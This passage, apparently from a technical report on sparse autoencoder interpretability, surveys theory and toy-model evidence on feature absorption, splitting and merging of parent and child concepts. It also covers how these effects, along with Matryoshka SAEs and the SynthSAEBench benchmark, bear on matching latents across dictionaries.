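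Dorrell concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". In the fruit family, his condition also rules out the dictionary that absorbs only apples, because its pear latent still fires only when its fruit latent does. The dictionary that absorbs both children satisfies the condition because none of its latents fires only when another does.

Leaving a child out of the dictionary can also distort the parent latent. Dorrell derives a similar condition on the reconstruction errors and applies it to dogs and labradors. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no labrador latent, the optimum merges the two concepts by mixing some of the labrador direction into "dog", even if the two directions are at right angles. This merging follows from the same dependence of child on parent.

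With unlimited latents, splitting goes much further. A unit-length latent that points in the same direction as an activation needs a strength equal to the activation's length. By the triangle inequality, two unit-length latents that add up to the same vector need at least as much strength in total. The loss is therefore lowest when each distinct direction in the data, measured from the bias, has its own latent. "Apple in a French recipe" would eventually get one, whether or not anyone regards it as a concept. Dorrell also gives a stopping rule: once no input has a remaining error longer than $\lambda$, adding latents to an optimal dictionary can't lower the loss.

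Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs. This is a weaker test than the number of pairs suggests. A child with a positive cosine to its parent passes if, on even one input, it fires at or above its average strength while the parent is silent. That average includes the inputs on which the child doesn't fire, so it is low for a rare latent, and a pair that is hierarchical 99.9% of the time can pass. Peng and colleagues searched for correlated activations and found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their Gemini dictionary of 131,072 latents. They used TopK, which Dorrell's theory doesn't cover, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that trained dictionaries can contain many latents that look like parents and children.

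Dorrell did find violations when he ran the same SAE on code and on French and German Wikipedia. A latent for French loan words rarely fired on the English training text, but it fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a latent for a grammatical use of "as" or "like" was. The pairs found by matching activations therefore depend on the choice of texts, since two latents can be unrelated on one set of texts and look like parent and child on another.

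Dorrell acknowledges the theory's main limits. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them may not be optimal. They also leave out the encoder, which restricts what a real SAE can compute.

### When parent and child can both survive

Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They prove that a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity contains latents that fire with the parent and with each of its children. Each family in their setup has one parent and two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. The dictionary recovers a family if that family is common enough compared with the total frequency of the families that don't fit in a dictionary of that size.

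The two theories can both be right because they concern different problems. Peng and colleagues minimise reconstruction error under a fixed limit on active latents. When the limit allows two latents, using only one brings no benefit, so the advantage that drives absorption disappears.

They also let the strengths of parent and child vary, and allow the child to be stronger than the parent. That makes absorption inaccurate, because latents along $f$ and $f + u$, with non-negative strengths, can only reconstruct activations in which fruit is at least as strong as apple. If an activation contains $0.5f + u$, the absorbed pair leaves an error, whereas the faithful pair reconstructs it exactly.

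A rough calculation shows how the penalty and this variation trade off. Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$, apple always has strength one, and fruit's strength on apples has mean one and variance $\sigma^2$. The faithful code costs $2\lambda$ per apple. A single absorbing latent at 45 degrees to both directions can't follow changes in fruit's strength relative to apple's, and leaves an average squared error of $\sigma^2/2$. Full absorption is cheaper than the faithful code when

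$$\lambda + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} < 2\lambda, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

For a variance of 0.1, this means a penalty above 0.05. Partly absorbed codes lie between the two, so a trained dictionary would probably change gradually as the penalty rises. If $\sigma^2$ is zero, any positive penalty is enough, as in Chanin and colleagues' proof.

The recovery theorem contains a constant whose value nobody has worked out, so we can't use it to tell whether 10,000 latents are enough or 10 million are needed. It concerns when latents fire and doesn't guarantee that their directions match the true ones. It also assumes that training has found a dictionary with an error close to the best possible, and that the limit on active latents equals the number of concepts present in each input, which nobody knows for a language model.

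### When one latent for the whole family is cheaper

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues compare two codes for a family whose members often occur together. The parent has direction $f$, and each child adds a residual direction $r_i$ of its own, scaled by $\alpha$. All these directions have length one and are at right angles. Each of the $K$ children in the family occurs independently with probability $p$, and contributes $f + \alpha r_i$. If the children in a set $S$ are active, and there are $k$ of them, the activation is

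$$x = k f + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

The objective is squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. One option is to give every child a latent along $f + \alpha r_i$. This reconstructs the activation perfectly with $k$ latents and costs $\lambda k$. The other option is a single latent along $f$, firing at strength $k$. It costs only $\lambda$ for activity but misses all the residuals. Since these are at right angles, their squared lengths add up to an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

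$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda < \lambda k$$

which gives the threshold

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. At a penalty of 0.4, the loss for two active children is 0.8 with separate latents and 0.9 with the shared one, so separate latents are better. For five, the losses are 2.0 and 1.65, so the shared latent is better. At the same penalty, separate latents can therefore give a lower loss on a text that mentions two fruits, while a single fruit latent gives a lower loss on a text that lists five.

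Zhang and colleagues call the single-latent outcome "absorption", but this report uses that term differently. The outcome is parent-only coding, which is closer to merging, though the penalty causes it rather than a shortage of latents. The alternative is splitting, since every child latent carries the parent direction. Absorption with a leftover parent latent can't arise in this model, because fruit never occurs without a particular fruit.

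The comparison also omits the faithful code, but this could never be the best code because it needs one latent for the parent and $k$ for the residuals, one more than the split code needs for the same perfect reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues also consider codes with a parent latent and some of the residuals. These beat parent-only coding only if $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$, and beat separate child latents only if $\lambda$ is above $\alpha^2$ by some margin, so they never beat both.

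If only one child is active, there is no threshold, because a child latent and a parent latent incur the same sparsity penalty and the child latent makes no error. Parent-only coding becomes preferable only when siblings occur together, as fruits do in a recipe. In the three-dictionary example, apples and pears never share an input, so this mechanism has no effect.

The threshold passes its synthetic checks, but most of these don't involve training. Zhang and colleagues generated 20,000 samples for each of 30 combinations of $K$ and $\alpha^2$, calculated the cost of both codes on every sample, and recorded the penalty at which parent-only coding had the lower cost on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. The largest difference from the predicted penalty was about 5%. Since the costs come from the same formulas as the threshold, the agreement mainly shows that the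 most common value of $k$ can be used in place of its whole distribution with little error.

Zhang and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the switch from child latents to a parent latent came within one budget of the predicted value, where a budget is the number of latents that may fire. All four misses were in families of 16 children, where the trained dictionaries kept a parent latent together with latents for the residuals. That mixture is never the cheapest code for a single sample, but a dictionary has to encode many samples with different numbers of active children. A fixed budget also differs from a penalty per latent, as they acknowledge.

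Their test on real dictionaries is less direct. For families of nouns in Pythia-160m, a small language model, they measured how much better the decoder directions aligned, on average, with the parent than with the children. Controlling for family size, this gap correlated with the theory's ordering of families at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, on families held out while they chose the measure. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce the result. But they had already replaced their preregistered measure, which depended too much on family size, and they used a different statistic in each layer. When they applied the layer 6 statistic to layer 11, they could no longer distinguish the result from random families ($p = 0.108$). The correlations suggest that family structure affects these dictionaries in roughly the predicted way. They don't locate a threshold, since a TopK dictionary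 has no $\lambda$ to compare with it.

### Splitting without meaningful pieces

The pieces of a split concept are not always recognisable cases of it. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences with two names, one of them repeated. Whether the repeated name comes first or second is a binary property, but their SAEs often split it across ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences, and these sets overlapped little and had no clear meaning.

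Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model. The data form two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with random noise in every direction. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre, and they tuned it to have the lowest loss they could find for each L1 penalty. They compared it with a dictionary of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from a scaled copy of the data, fitting only one scale setting for each penalty. The random dictionary had the lower total loss for every penalty they considered, up to the point where the two-latent dictionary had almost stopped firing.

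The likely reason is the noise, which has an expected squared length of 100. Two latents along a single line can't capture any of the noise in the other 99 dimensions, while a thousand scattered latents can each capture a little of it. More training data wouldn't help the two-latent dictionary, because the random dictionary doesn't depend on a particular training sample. Makelov and colleagues also trained large SAEs on the same data, and these used many latents too.

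This is numerical evidence about two clouds of points, not a proof, and the toy example contains no parent or child. It shows that a lower loss can come with a worse account of the two groups the experimenters built in. It doesn't show that a random dictionary would beat a sensible one of the same size, because the random dictionary has 500 times as many latents. Splits like these would be hard to match. By the square-root rule, each of ten equal pieces would score only 0.32 by activation against an unsplit latent. Two runs with identical settings might also produce different pieces, although Makelov and colleagues found that the pieces in GPT-2 were more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

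### What puts two dictionaries on different sides

Dictionary size has the clearest effect. The table shows the code with the lowest error for the fruit family, where 60% of inputs are apples, 20% pears and 20% bowls. In the first three rows, only one latent may fire on each input. The last column shows whether one-to-one matching by activation finds a match for the faithful fruit latent at a cutoff of 0.7.

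| Latents for the family | Code | Squared error per fruit input | Is "fruit" matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one blend of everything | 0.35 | yes |
| 2 | apple + fruit; a blend of pears and bowls | 0.08 | no |
| 3 | apple + fruit; pear + fruit; bowls only | 0 | no |
| 3, two may fire | the faithful code becomes possible | 0 | yes, if training finds it |

The parent is therefore easiest to match when the dictionary is either very small or large in both size and L0. Peng and colleagues describe the same sequence, as a sketch rather than a theorem, in which small dictionaries merge a family, medium ones split it and large ones recover it. This sequence implies that a small and a large dictionary may share a parent that a medium one seems to lack.

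The last two rows have the same number of latents and differ only in how many may fire, so equal size alone doesn't make two dictionaries comparable. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the latent for text beginning with "a" got worse at medium dictionary sizes and recovered at larger ones, but the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same L0 as the largest. Small differences in penalty can matter too. For five active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the *HiPACE* threshold is 0.3125, so penalties of 0.30 and 0.33 favour opposite codes. The training method may also move the threshold. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that in a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, a parent latent in the smallest dictionary would lower the threshold to $\alpha^2$, or 0.25 here, if one forms.

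Concept frequency matters because families share a limited number of latents. In the table, a second latent removes 0.27 of squared error per fruit input, and a third removes 0.08. Suppose one spare latent could be either a third for fruit or a second for another family with the same structure. Adding it to fruit reduces the total error more only if fruit is at least 3.5 times as common. A dictionary trained on cookbooks might therefore split fruit completely while one of the same size trained on news keeps a single blend, even if the underlying models represent fruit identically.

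Frequencies within the family have a similar effect. With two latents, apples get their own because they are the most common fruit, and pears share a latent with bowls. If pears were the most common fruit in the other model's data, its dictionary would have a latent for pears and another shared by apples and bowls. Neither dictionary would have a latent for fruit in general, and each would lack a clean latent for the fruit that has its own latent in the other.

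## Small toy models: one planted hierarchy, one dictionary at a time

The theories above describe the code with the lowest loss, but training may not find it. Researchers have tested whether it does by training small SAEs on a handful of planted concepts. These studies compare each dictionary with the planted concepts, but never with another trained dictionary. The match scores below for pairs of dictionaries are therefore inferences, calculated from the reported firing patterns or from simple assumptions about them.

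### Four concepts and four latents

The original toy model of absorption, in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), has four concepts with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. Concept 0 occurs in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%, always at strength one. The SAE has four latents and a very small L1 coefficient (0.00003), and it trains on 100 million activations. When the concepts occur independently, the SAE recovers all four, and each latent's encoder and decoder both match exactly one planted direction.

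In the next experiment, the only change was that concept 1, still present in 5% of inputs, occurred only when concept 0 was present, which made it a child of concept 0. The parent's latent kept a perfect decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative component along the child's direction, so the latent did not fire when the child was present. The child's latent still responded only to the child's direction, but its decoder direction was now a mixture of child and parent. On an input with both concepts, the child's latent fired at 1.42 and the parent's at zero. These values almost exactly match those in the invented dictionary that absorbs apples, where the apple latent fires at $\sqrt 2$. The two unrelated concepts kept clean latents.

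So ordinary training reached the code that ranks first in the proof in *A is for Absorption*. This result would barely affect a comparison with a faithful dictionary, because the parent's latent would still have the match score of 0.89 given earlier.

### When strengths vary or the hierarchy has exceptions

Two variations bring the toy model closer to real data. In one, the parent's strength varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the other, the child occurs with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The table gives the strength of the parent's latent, then the child's, on sample inputs where the planted concepts have strength one.

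| Planted data and L1 coefficient | Parent alone | Parent and child | Child alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy, fixed strengths | 0.99; 0 | 0; 1.42 | never occurs |
| Strict hierarchy, parent's strength varies | 1.14; 0 | 0.20; 1.37 | never occurs |
| 95% co-occurrence, 0.005 | 1.00; 0 | 0.61; 1.07 | 0; 0.93 |
| 95% co-occurrence, 0.02 | 0.98; 0 | 0; 1.40 | 0; 0.70 |

When strengths varied, absorption became partial. The child's latent fired at 1.37 in every sample input with both concepts, so it always supplied the same amount of the parent's direction. The parent's latent supplied some of the rest, firing at 0.20 when the parent had strength 1.0, at 0.10 when it had strength 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. This agrees with the earlier calculation that variation in the parent's strength works against full absorption. If the parent's latent typically fired at 0.20 on inputs with both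 concepts, its match score with a faithful latent would rise from 0.89 to about 0.93.

As the theory predicts, absorption adds error when the child occurs without its parent. At the weaker penalty, the parent's latent therefore kept firing on inputs containing both concepts, at 0.61. At the stronger penalty it stopped firing on those inputs, and the child's latent fired at 0.70 when the child was alone. If that latent's direction was an equal mix of the two concepts, as its activation of 1.40 on inputs containing both suggests, it then reconstructed half of the child and added half of the absent parent. The reduction in loss on the other 95% of the child's occurrences outweighed this error.

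The two SAEs trained on the imperfect hierarchy differ only in their sparsity penalty. At the original firing rates, their parent latents would score about 0.96 with each other, so a matching method would show no difference between them. The score would drop below 0.7 only if children like this one made up about 74% of the parent's occurrences. Different penalties can therefore hide a shared parent, but a single rare child isn't enough to cause this.

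Real absorption may not involve strict hierarchies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined absorbing latents in TopK SAEs and found none that lay inside the parent's latent. In 99.99% of cases, neither latent contained the other. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts in which the SAE uses the more specific one. Part of this result may follow from absorption itself, since a parent latent that no longer fires on "short" no longer covers the cases of the "short" latent. Still, the result suggests that the toy model with exceptions is more realistic. They also found that each absorbing latent took over only about 1% of the cases the parent missed, so the loss in real dictionaries may come from many small child latents rather than one large one.

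Firing patterns can also suggest hierarchies that don't exist. *Tree SAE* (Cao and Thai, 2026) shows that a common test for parenthood, whether the child fires only when the parent does, often pairs unrelated concepts. In a toy model the experimenter knows which concept is the parent, but a researcher who relies on co-firing in a trained dictionary may mistake unrelated concepts for parent and child.

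### Tied weights

Absorption in the four-concept toy requires the parent's latent to have "parent minus child" as its encoder direction but only "parent" as its decoder direction. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* ties the weights, which forces each latent to use the same direction for both. A tied latent could use "parent minus child" to stay off when the child is present, but it would then reconstruct every parent-only input with an error. The tied SAE recovered all four concepts.

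Tying also worked when the directions could not all be at right angles. With ten concepts in nine dimensions, each pair of directions had a cosine of roughly 0.1 or −0.1. An ordinary SAE still absorbed the parent. A tied SAE recovered all ten concepts, though its reconstruction error was no longer zero.

In the comments on the post, a reader objected that SAEs on real problems are much less sparse with tied weights, and that the latents found with untied weights are mostly interpretable and useful. The reply was that sparsity gained through absorption is no benefit, because it makes the latents less interpretable. The toy model can't be used to settle this, since its concepts are too simple for an untied encoder to add anything useful.

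The toy model implies that architecture alone can produce a mismatch between two dictionaries. A tied SAE and an untied one trained on the same activations would detect the parent in different cases. Two untied SAEs would probably match, because both would miss the parent in the same cases.

### Too many latents, or too few

Tying the weights did not solve the problem in a real model. The same researchers trained tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found signs of absorption or something like it. One possible reason is that nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, so its SAE will almost never have exactly the right number of latents. Follow-up toy models therefore varied the number of latents.

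An ordinary SAE with too many latents can learn concepts that are not in the data. The researchers planted four independent concepts, each present in 20% of inputs, and trained an SAE with eight latents. Two of the four spare latents died, meaning they never fired. A third duplicated an existing latent. The fourth fired when concepts 0 and 1 occurred together by chance, and the separate latents for those two concepts did not fire on those inputs. A tied SAE with eight latents found the four planted concepts, and its other four latents died. Tied SAEs with spare latents also recovered a parent with two children.

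The combined latent has the structure that Bussmann and colleagues call composition. Concepts 0 and 1 occur together in 4% of inputs, which is a fifth of the inputs containing each one. A clean latent for either concept would therefore score 0.89 with its reduced counterpart but only 0.45 with the combined latent. Matching against a dictionary of the right size would pair all four planted concepts and leave the combined latent unmatched. A researcher might mistake it for a concept that only one model has, although nobody planted such a concept in either.

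Having too few latents causes a different problem, which tied weights don't prevent. The next toy model has 20 concepts but only five latents. Concepts 4 to 8 matter most for reconstruction, as measured by frequency times squared strength. When all 20 concepts were independent, the SAE learned exactly these five. The researchers then made concept 12 the parent of concepts 5 and 7. The latents for 5 and 7 each picked up part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's direction. The negative components probably correct for counting the parent twice when both children are present.

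When the concepts were independent, the SAE had a separate latent for concept 6, the most important of the 20. Once concept 6 became the parent of concepts 5 and 7, the three shared two mixed latents. This freed a latent, which then represented concept 3, even though concept 3 is unrelated to the other three.

Suppose two models represent the same 20 concepts, but their training texts differ, so that concepts 5 and 7 imply concept 6 in one model's texts and are independent of it in the other's. Two dictionaries of five latents, one for each model, would then disagree about concept 3 as well as about concepts 5, 6 and 7. Concept 3 would wrongly appear to be missing from one model because of a hierarchy among other concepts.

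A mixed latent fires at several distinct strengths, depending on which of its concepts are present, so the researchers also tried to remedy the mixing by penalizing the weaker firings. In the toy model with concept 12 as the parent, this recovered clean directions. With concept 6 as the parent, the latents were also clean, but none represented concept 6. A dictionary can therefore have only clean latents and still lack the most important parent. The researchers had not managed to get this penalty working well on real language models.

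### How one latent merges a parent and its child

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the simplest case of an SAE with too few latents, in which a single latent must represent two orthogonal concepts. The main concept occurs in 25% of inputs. Only the frequency of the second concept changes between experiments.

| Relation | Second concept when the main one is present | Second concept when it is absent | What the latent learned |
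|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | the main concept only |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | the main concept plus some of its child |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | a similar mixture, but only under a weak penalty |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | the main concept minus some of the other |

In the hierarchy, the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. This symmetry distinguishes merging from absorption, which changes the encoder of one latent and the decoder of another. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the mixture, because the child never occurs without the parent, so adding some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. When the two are only positively correlated, the child sometimes occurs without the parent, and adding its direction does make the latent fire on more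 inputs. That is why, in the correlated case, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixture that appeared at 0.001.

To find the cause of the merging, the team rotated a single tied latent from the parent's direction to the child's and calculated the loss at each step. The loss was always lowest somewhere between the parent alone and an equal mix of the two, and an L1 penalty of 0.1 did not move this minimum. This confirms that the reconstruction error causes the merging. SAEs with two latents recovered both concepts in the positively and negatively correlated toys, but in a strict hierarchy, a second latent leads to absorption.

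A short calculation agrees with the trained result. Let $q$ be the share of the parent's occurrences that include the child. Ignoring the bias, the single direction $f + r u$ with the lowest squared error satisfies

$$q r^2 + (1-q)\, r - q = 0$$

For $q = 0.2$ this gives $r = 0.24$, close to the trained value of one quarter. The merged latent then has a decoder cosine of 0.97 with the parent and an activation similarity above 0.99 with a faithful parent latent. The decoder cosine stays above 0.7 however common the child is. So when a parent has one equally strong child, a merged latent alone does little to make the parent harder to match.

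The picture changes when the other dictionary is wide enough to absorb. The narrow dictionary's latent fires on every occurrence of the parent, and more strongly when the child is there, with strengths in the ratio $1$ to $1 + r$. The wide dictionary's parent latent fires only when the child is absent. By the square-root rule they score

$$s_{\text{act}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{(1-q) + q\,(1+r)^2}}$$

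This is 0.85 for $q = 0.2$ and falls below 0.7 once the child accounts for about 34% of the parent's occurrences, compared with 51% when matching a faithful dictionary to an absorbing one. The distortions add up because merging puts extra weight on the inputs that absorption removes. Past about 34%, the merged latent best matches the wide dictionary's child latent, which leaves that dictionary's parent latent unmatched.

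Real dictionaries of different widths seem to differ in this way. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in the wider and sparser SAEs of Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma models. To test for merging, *Feature Hedging* added 64 latents to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, though it didn't reach zero even at 65,536. Comparing a small dictionary with a large one is therefore likely to mean comparing merged parents with absorbed ones.

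### An L0 below the true number of concepts

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix concepts together if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. One concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE from the correct dictionary but gave it an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four concepts each took on some of the concept they were correlated with, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative.

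In a larger toy model with 50 correlated concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with its L0 set to 11 was again correct. At 18 it still had many correct latents, but at 5 every latent was a mixture. The SAE at 5 nevertheless had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a correct dictionary limited to the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean discarding the correct one.

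These toy models contain correlations rather than strict hierarchies, so they don't show that the right L0 would prevent absorption. They do predict that two dictionaries with L0s of 5 and 11 would differ in nearly every latent, whereas absorption damages particular families. Common concepts were damaged most at an L0 of 5, and a parent is always at least as common as its children, so parents would probably be among the worst matches.

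Two dictionaries with the same width and final L0 could also disagree because their training schedules differed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs that finished at the correct L0 of 11 but started at other values. The one that started at 20 recovered the correct concepts, while the one that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents, apparently because further training did not easily undo the mixtures it had learned early. The average absolute cosine between latents of the same dictionary was lowest at the true L0, so a researcher without access to the planted concepts could still check this warning sign in each dictionary before comparing them.

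### Nested dictionaries and a tree of concepts

Matryoshka SAEs change the objective so that a parent's latent can't rely on its children. If $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the reconstruction loss is a sum over several values of $m$:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert^2$$

When the first $m$ latents include "fruit" but not "apple", the fruit latent has to cover apples too, because leaving them out would raise the loss.

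Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a tree of planted concepts in a 20-dimensional space. A concept can occur only if its parent does, and then with a set probability. Some siblings exclude each other. (Larger benchmarks such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) plant many such trees.) They trained a plain SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. For each batch, the Matryoshka SAE used ten nested dictionary sizes, nine drawn at random and one always the full dictionary. Its sparsity penalty was adjusted automatically to bring the average number of active latents per input towards 1.23, the true average number of concepts.

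The plain SAE showed absorption. Its parent latents did not fire when their children were present, and the decoder directions of parents and children overlapped heavily. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents fired whether or not a child was present, and the decoder directions matched the planted ones with only small deviations. The Matryoshka SAE was somewhat less reliable in a closely related version of the toy model. It found the true concepts in most runs, but in others a latent got stuck in a bad state.

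If a researcher matched the two SAEs from this toy, their parent latents would disagree on every input where a child is present. Whether the parents looked unshared would depend on how much of each parent's activity its children covered. Real dictionaries show a similar gap between the architectures. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The BatchTopK SAEs also spread the information about a word's first letter over three latents on average, compared with one for the Matryoshka SAEs. Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same activations, so these differences can't come from the language model.

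### Why the inner level isn't clean

The small deviations in the Matryoshka toy model had a systematic cause. Parent latents contained a little of their children, and child latents contained a small negative amount of their siblings. Both effects remained even when every training batch included every possible nested size.

A simpler toy model, with one parent and two children, explains this. In a Matryoshka SAE whose inner level is a single latent, that latent learned the parent plus some of both children. An ordinary SAE with only one latent learned the same mixture. The single-latent experiments in *Feature Hedging* confirm that a small dictionary merges features. The case for nesting depends on a small dictionary learning clean parents, as does the lower threshold that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues propose for Matryoshka SAEs.

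Researchers disagreed about whether the mixture is a mistake. Suppose each of two children accounts for 40% of the parent's occurrences and they never occur together. The data then form three clusters in roughly similar directions, and a latent for "any of these clusters" would naturally lean towards the children. The counterargument was that an SAE should recover the true concepts at least in a toy model where they are known, because otherwise there is little reason to trust it on a language model.

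The mixture matters less for matching across models than it does in the objection. With those frequencies, the best single direction has a decoder cosine of 0.86 with the parent, but its activation similarity with a faithful parent latent is 0.99, because it fires on every occurrence of the parent and only its strength varies. The mixture would therefore hardly affect a comparison based on firing patterns. Absorption would affect it, because the parent latent fails to fire on some occurrences of the parent. For this purpose, mild merging looks better than absorption, even if it makes the latent's direction less accurate.

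Nesting has other weaknesses that these toy models don't resolve. It protects a parent from absorption only if some nested size includes the parent's latent but not the child's. If both latents are in the innermost level, or next to each other in the order, little prevents absorption. The child's latent might also form first when the child is much stronger than the parent. A parent with strength 2 in 30% of inputs accounts for 1.2 units of expected squared error, whereas a child with strength 10 in 15% of inputs accounts for 15, so training would favor placing the child in the inner level.

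Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the two distortions cancel by giving the inner level's loss an adjustable weight $\beta$. This could work because merging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Their toy model has a parent in 25% of inputs and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's occurrences. They initialized every SAE with the correct dictionary and then trained it. With $\beta = 0$, which is equivalent to a plain SAE, the parent's latent showed absorption. When only the inner loss shaped that latent, it showed merging. The result was nearly perfect at $\beta = 0.25$.

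The balance was harder to find when the children's frequencies differed, at 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences. The best single weight, about 0.17, left the most common child slightly merged into the parent's latent and the rarest slightly absorbed. Two Matryoshka dictionaries with different weights, or with the same weight and different child frequencies, could therefore have parent latents that err in opposite directions.

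The change in frequencies also matters for plain SAEs. If the three children occur independently, the parent appears without any of them in 61% of its occurrences in the first version of the toy and 39% in the second. A parent latent that didn't fire when a child was present would score 0.78 against one that fired whenever the parent was present in the first version, and 0.63 in the second. With a cutoff of 0.7, a matching method would report the parent as unshared in the second version, even though both dictionaries describe the same four concepts.

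## Large synthetic benchmarks with thousands of planted concepts

A toy model with four concepts leaves out much of what makes a language model's dictionary hard to train. A real model has thousands of concepts with very different frequencies, their directions interfere with each other, and the dictionary has far fewer latents than there are concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to add these complications while keeping every concept known. Its standard data set has 16,384 planted concepts in a 768-dimensional space, and an average input contains 34 of these concepts.

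### How the benchmark plants its concepts

Each concept has a random unit vector in a 768-dimensional space. There are so many concepts that a typical one has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would overlap to a similar degree in about 2,000 dimensions.

Of the 16,384 concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Every parent has four children, and each tree has three levels below its root, so the levels contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 concepts. The other 5,504 concepts are flat, with no parents or children.

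For each input, the generator draws one random number per concept and switches on the concepts whose numbers exceed a threshold, which depends on how common the concept should be. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some concepts in different trees occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Each active concept gets a strength, typically between 4 and 5. The generator then works down each tree from the root and switches off every child whose parent is absent. If several siblings are still on, it keeps one at random. It also scales a child's strength by its parent's, so "poodle" is stronger when "dog" is stronger. Finally, it adds up the directions of the active concepts and a constant offset.

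Scaling children by their parents probably encourages absorption, because it removes some of the variation in relative strength that works against it.

The frequencies matter even more. They follow a curve from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, and the generator assigns them level by level, so roots are the most common and flat concepts the rarest. A correction raises the children's sampling rates to compensate for the occurrences they lose when a parent is absent or a sibling wins. Working through these settings, with the curve scaled linearly between its two limits, shows that most parents hardly ever occur alone. One of the four children is present in about 35% of the occurrences of the most common root, in 86% for the tenth most common, and in 87% or more for every rarer parent. (This is a calculation from the published settings, not a published result. It also gives an average of 34 concepts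 per input, 25 of them among the 4,096 most frequent, and both figures agree with the reported ones.)

A parent latent that stopped firing whenever a child was present would therefore lose nearly all its cases. By the square-root rule, its activation score against a faithful latent would be at most about 0.36. If four equally common children took over all the parent's cases, each would score about 0.5, so no single latent would reach a cutoff of 0.7. This makes the benchmark a demanding test, but it may also overstate how often absorption hides parents in real text, where people do write "fruit" without naming a particular fruit.

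### Two scores against the truth

Because the planted directions are known, a researcher can score each half of a latent separately. Let $p_i$ be the planted directions and $d_j$ the decoder directions of a dictionary. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is really an average cosine. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents with planted directions one to one, and the score is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,n)} \sum_{(i,j)} |\langle p_i, d_j\rangle|$$

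where the sum runs over the matched pairs, $m$ is the number of latents and $n$ the number of planted concepts. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has 4,096 pairs, and the 12,288 concepts left without a partner don't lower its score. The score also has a floor well above zero, since even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of so many planted ones.

The other score concerns firing. It takes the planted concept whose direction is closest to the latent's and treats the latent as a detector for that concept. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them as

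$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the benchmark averages it over latents. Absorption lowers the parent latent's recall. Several latents may have the same closest concept here, so a separate uniqueness score gives the number of different concepts that the latents track, divided by the number of latents.

### Results by architecture and L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million inputs each. The table gives the scores that *SynthSAEBench* reports at an L0 of 25, then at 20. JumpReLU is an SAE in which each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and a score of 1 is perfect.

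| Architecture | MCC | F1 | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.79; 0.75 | 0.88; 0.86 | 1.00; 0.99 | 0.78; 0.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76; 0.75 | 0.73; 0.82 | 0.98; 0.98 | 0.79; 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.75; 0.74 | 0.73; 0.82 | 0.99; 0.98 | 0.80; 0.79 |
| Standard L1 | 0.60; 0.58 | 0.56; 0.58 | 0.90; 0.85 | 0.77; 0.75 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.69; 0.67 | 0.45; 0.44 | 0.83; 0.76 | 0.84; 0.83 |

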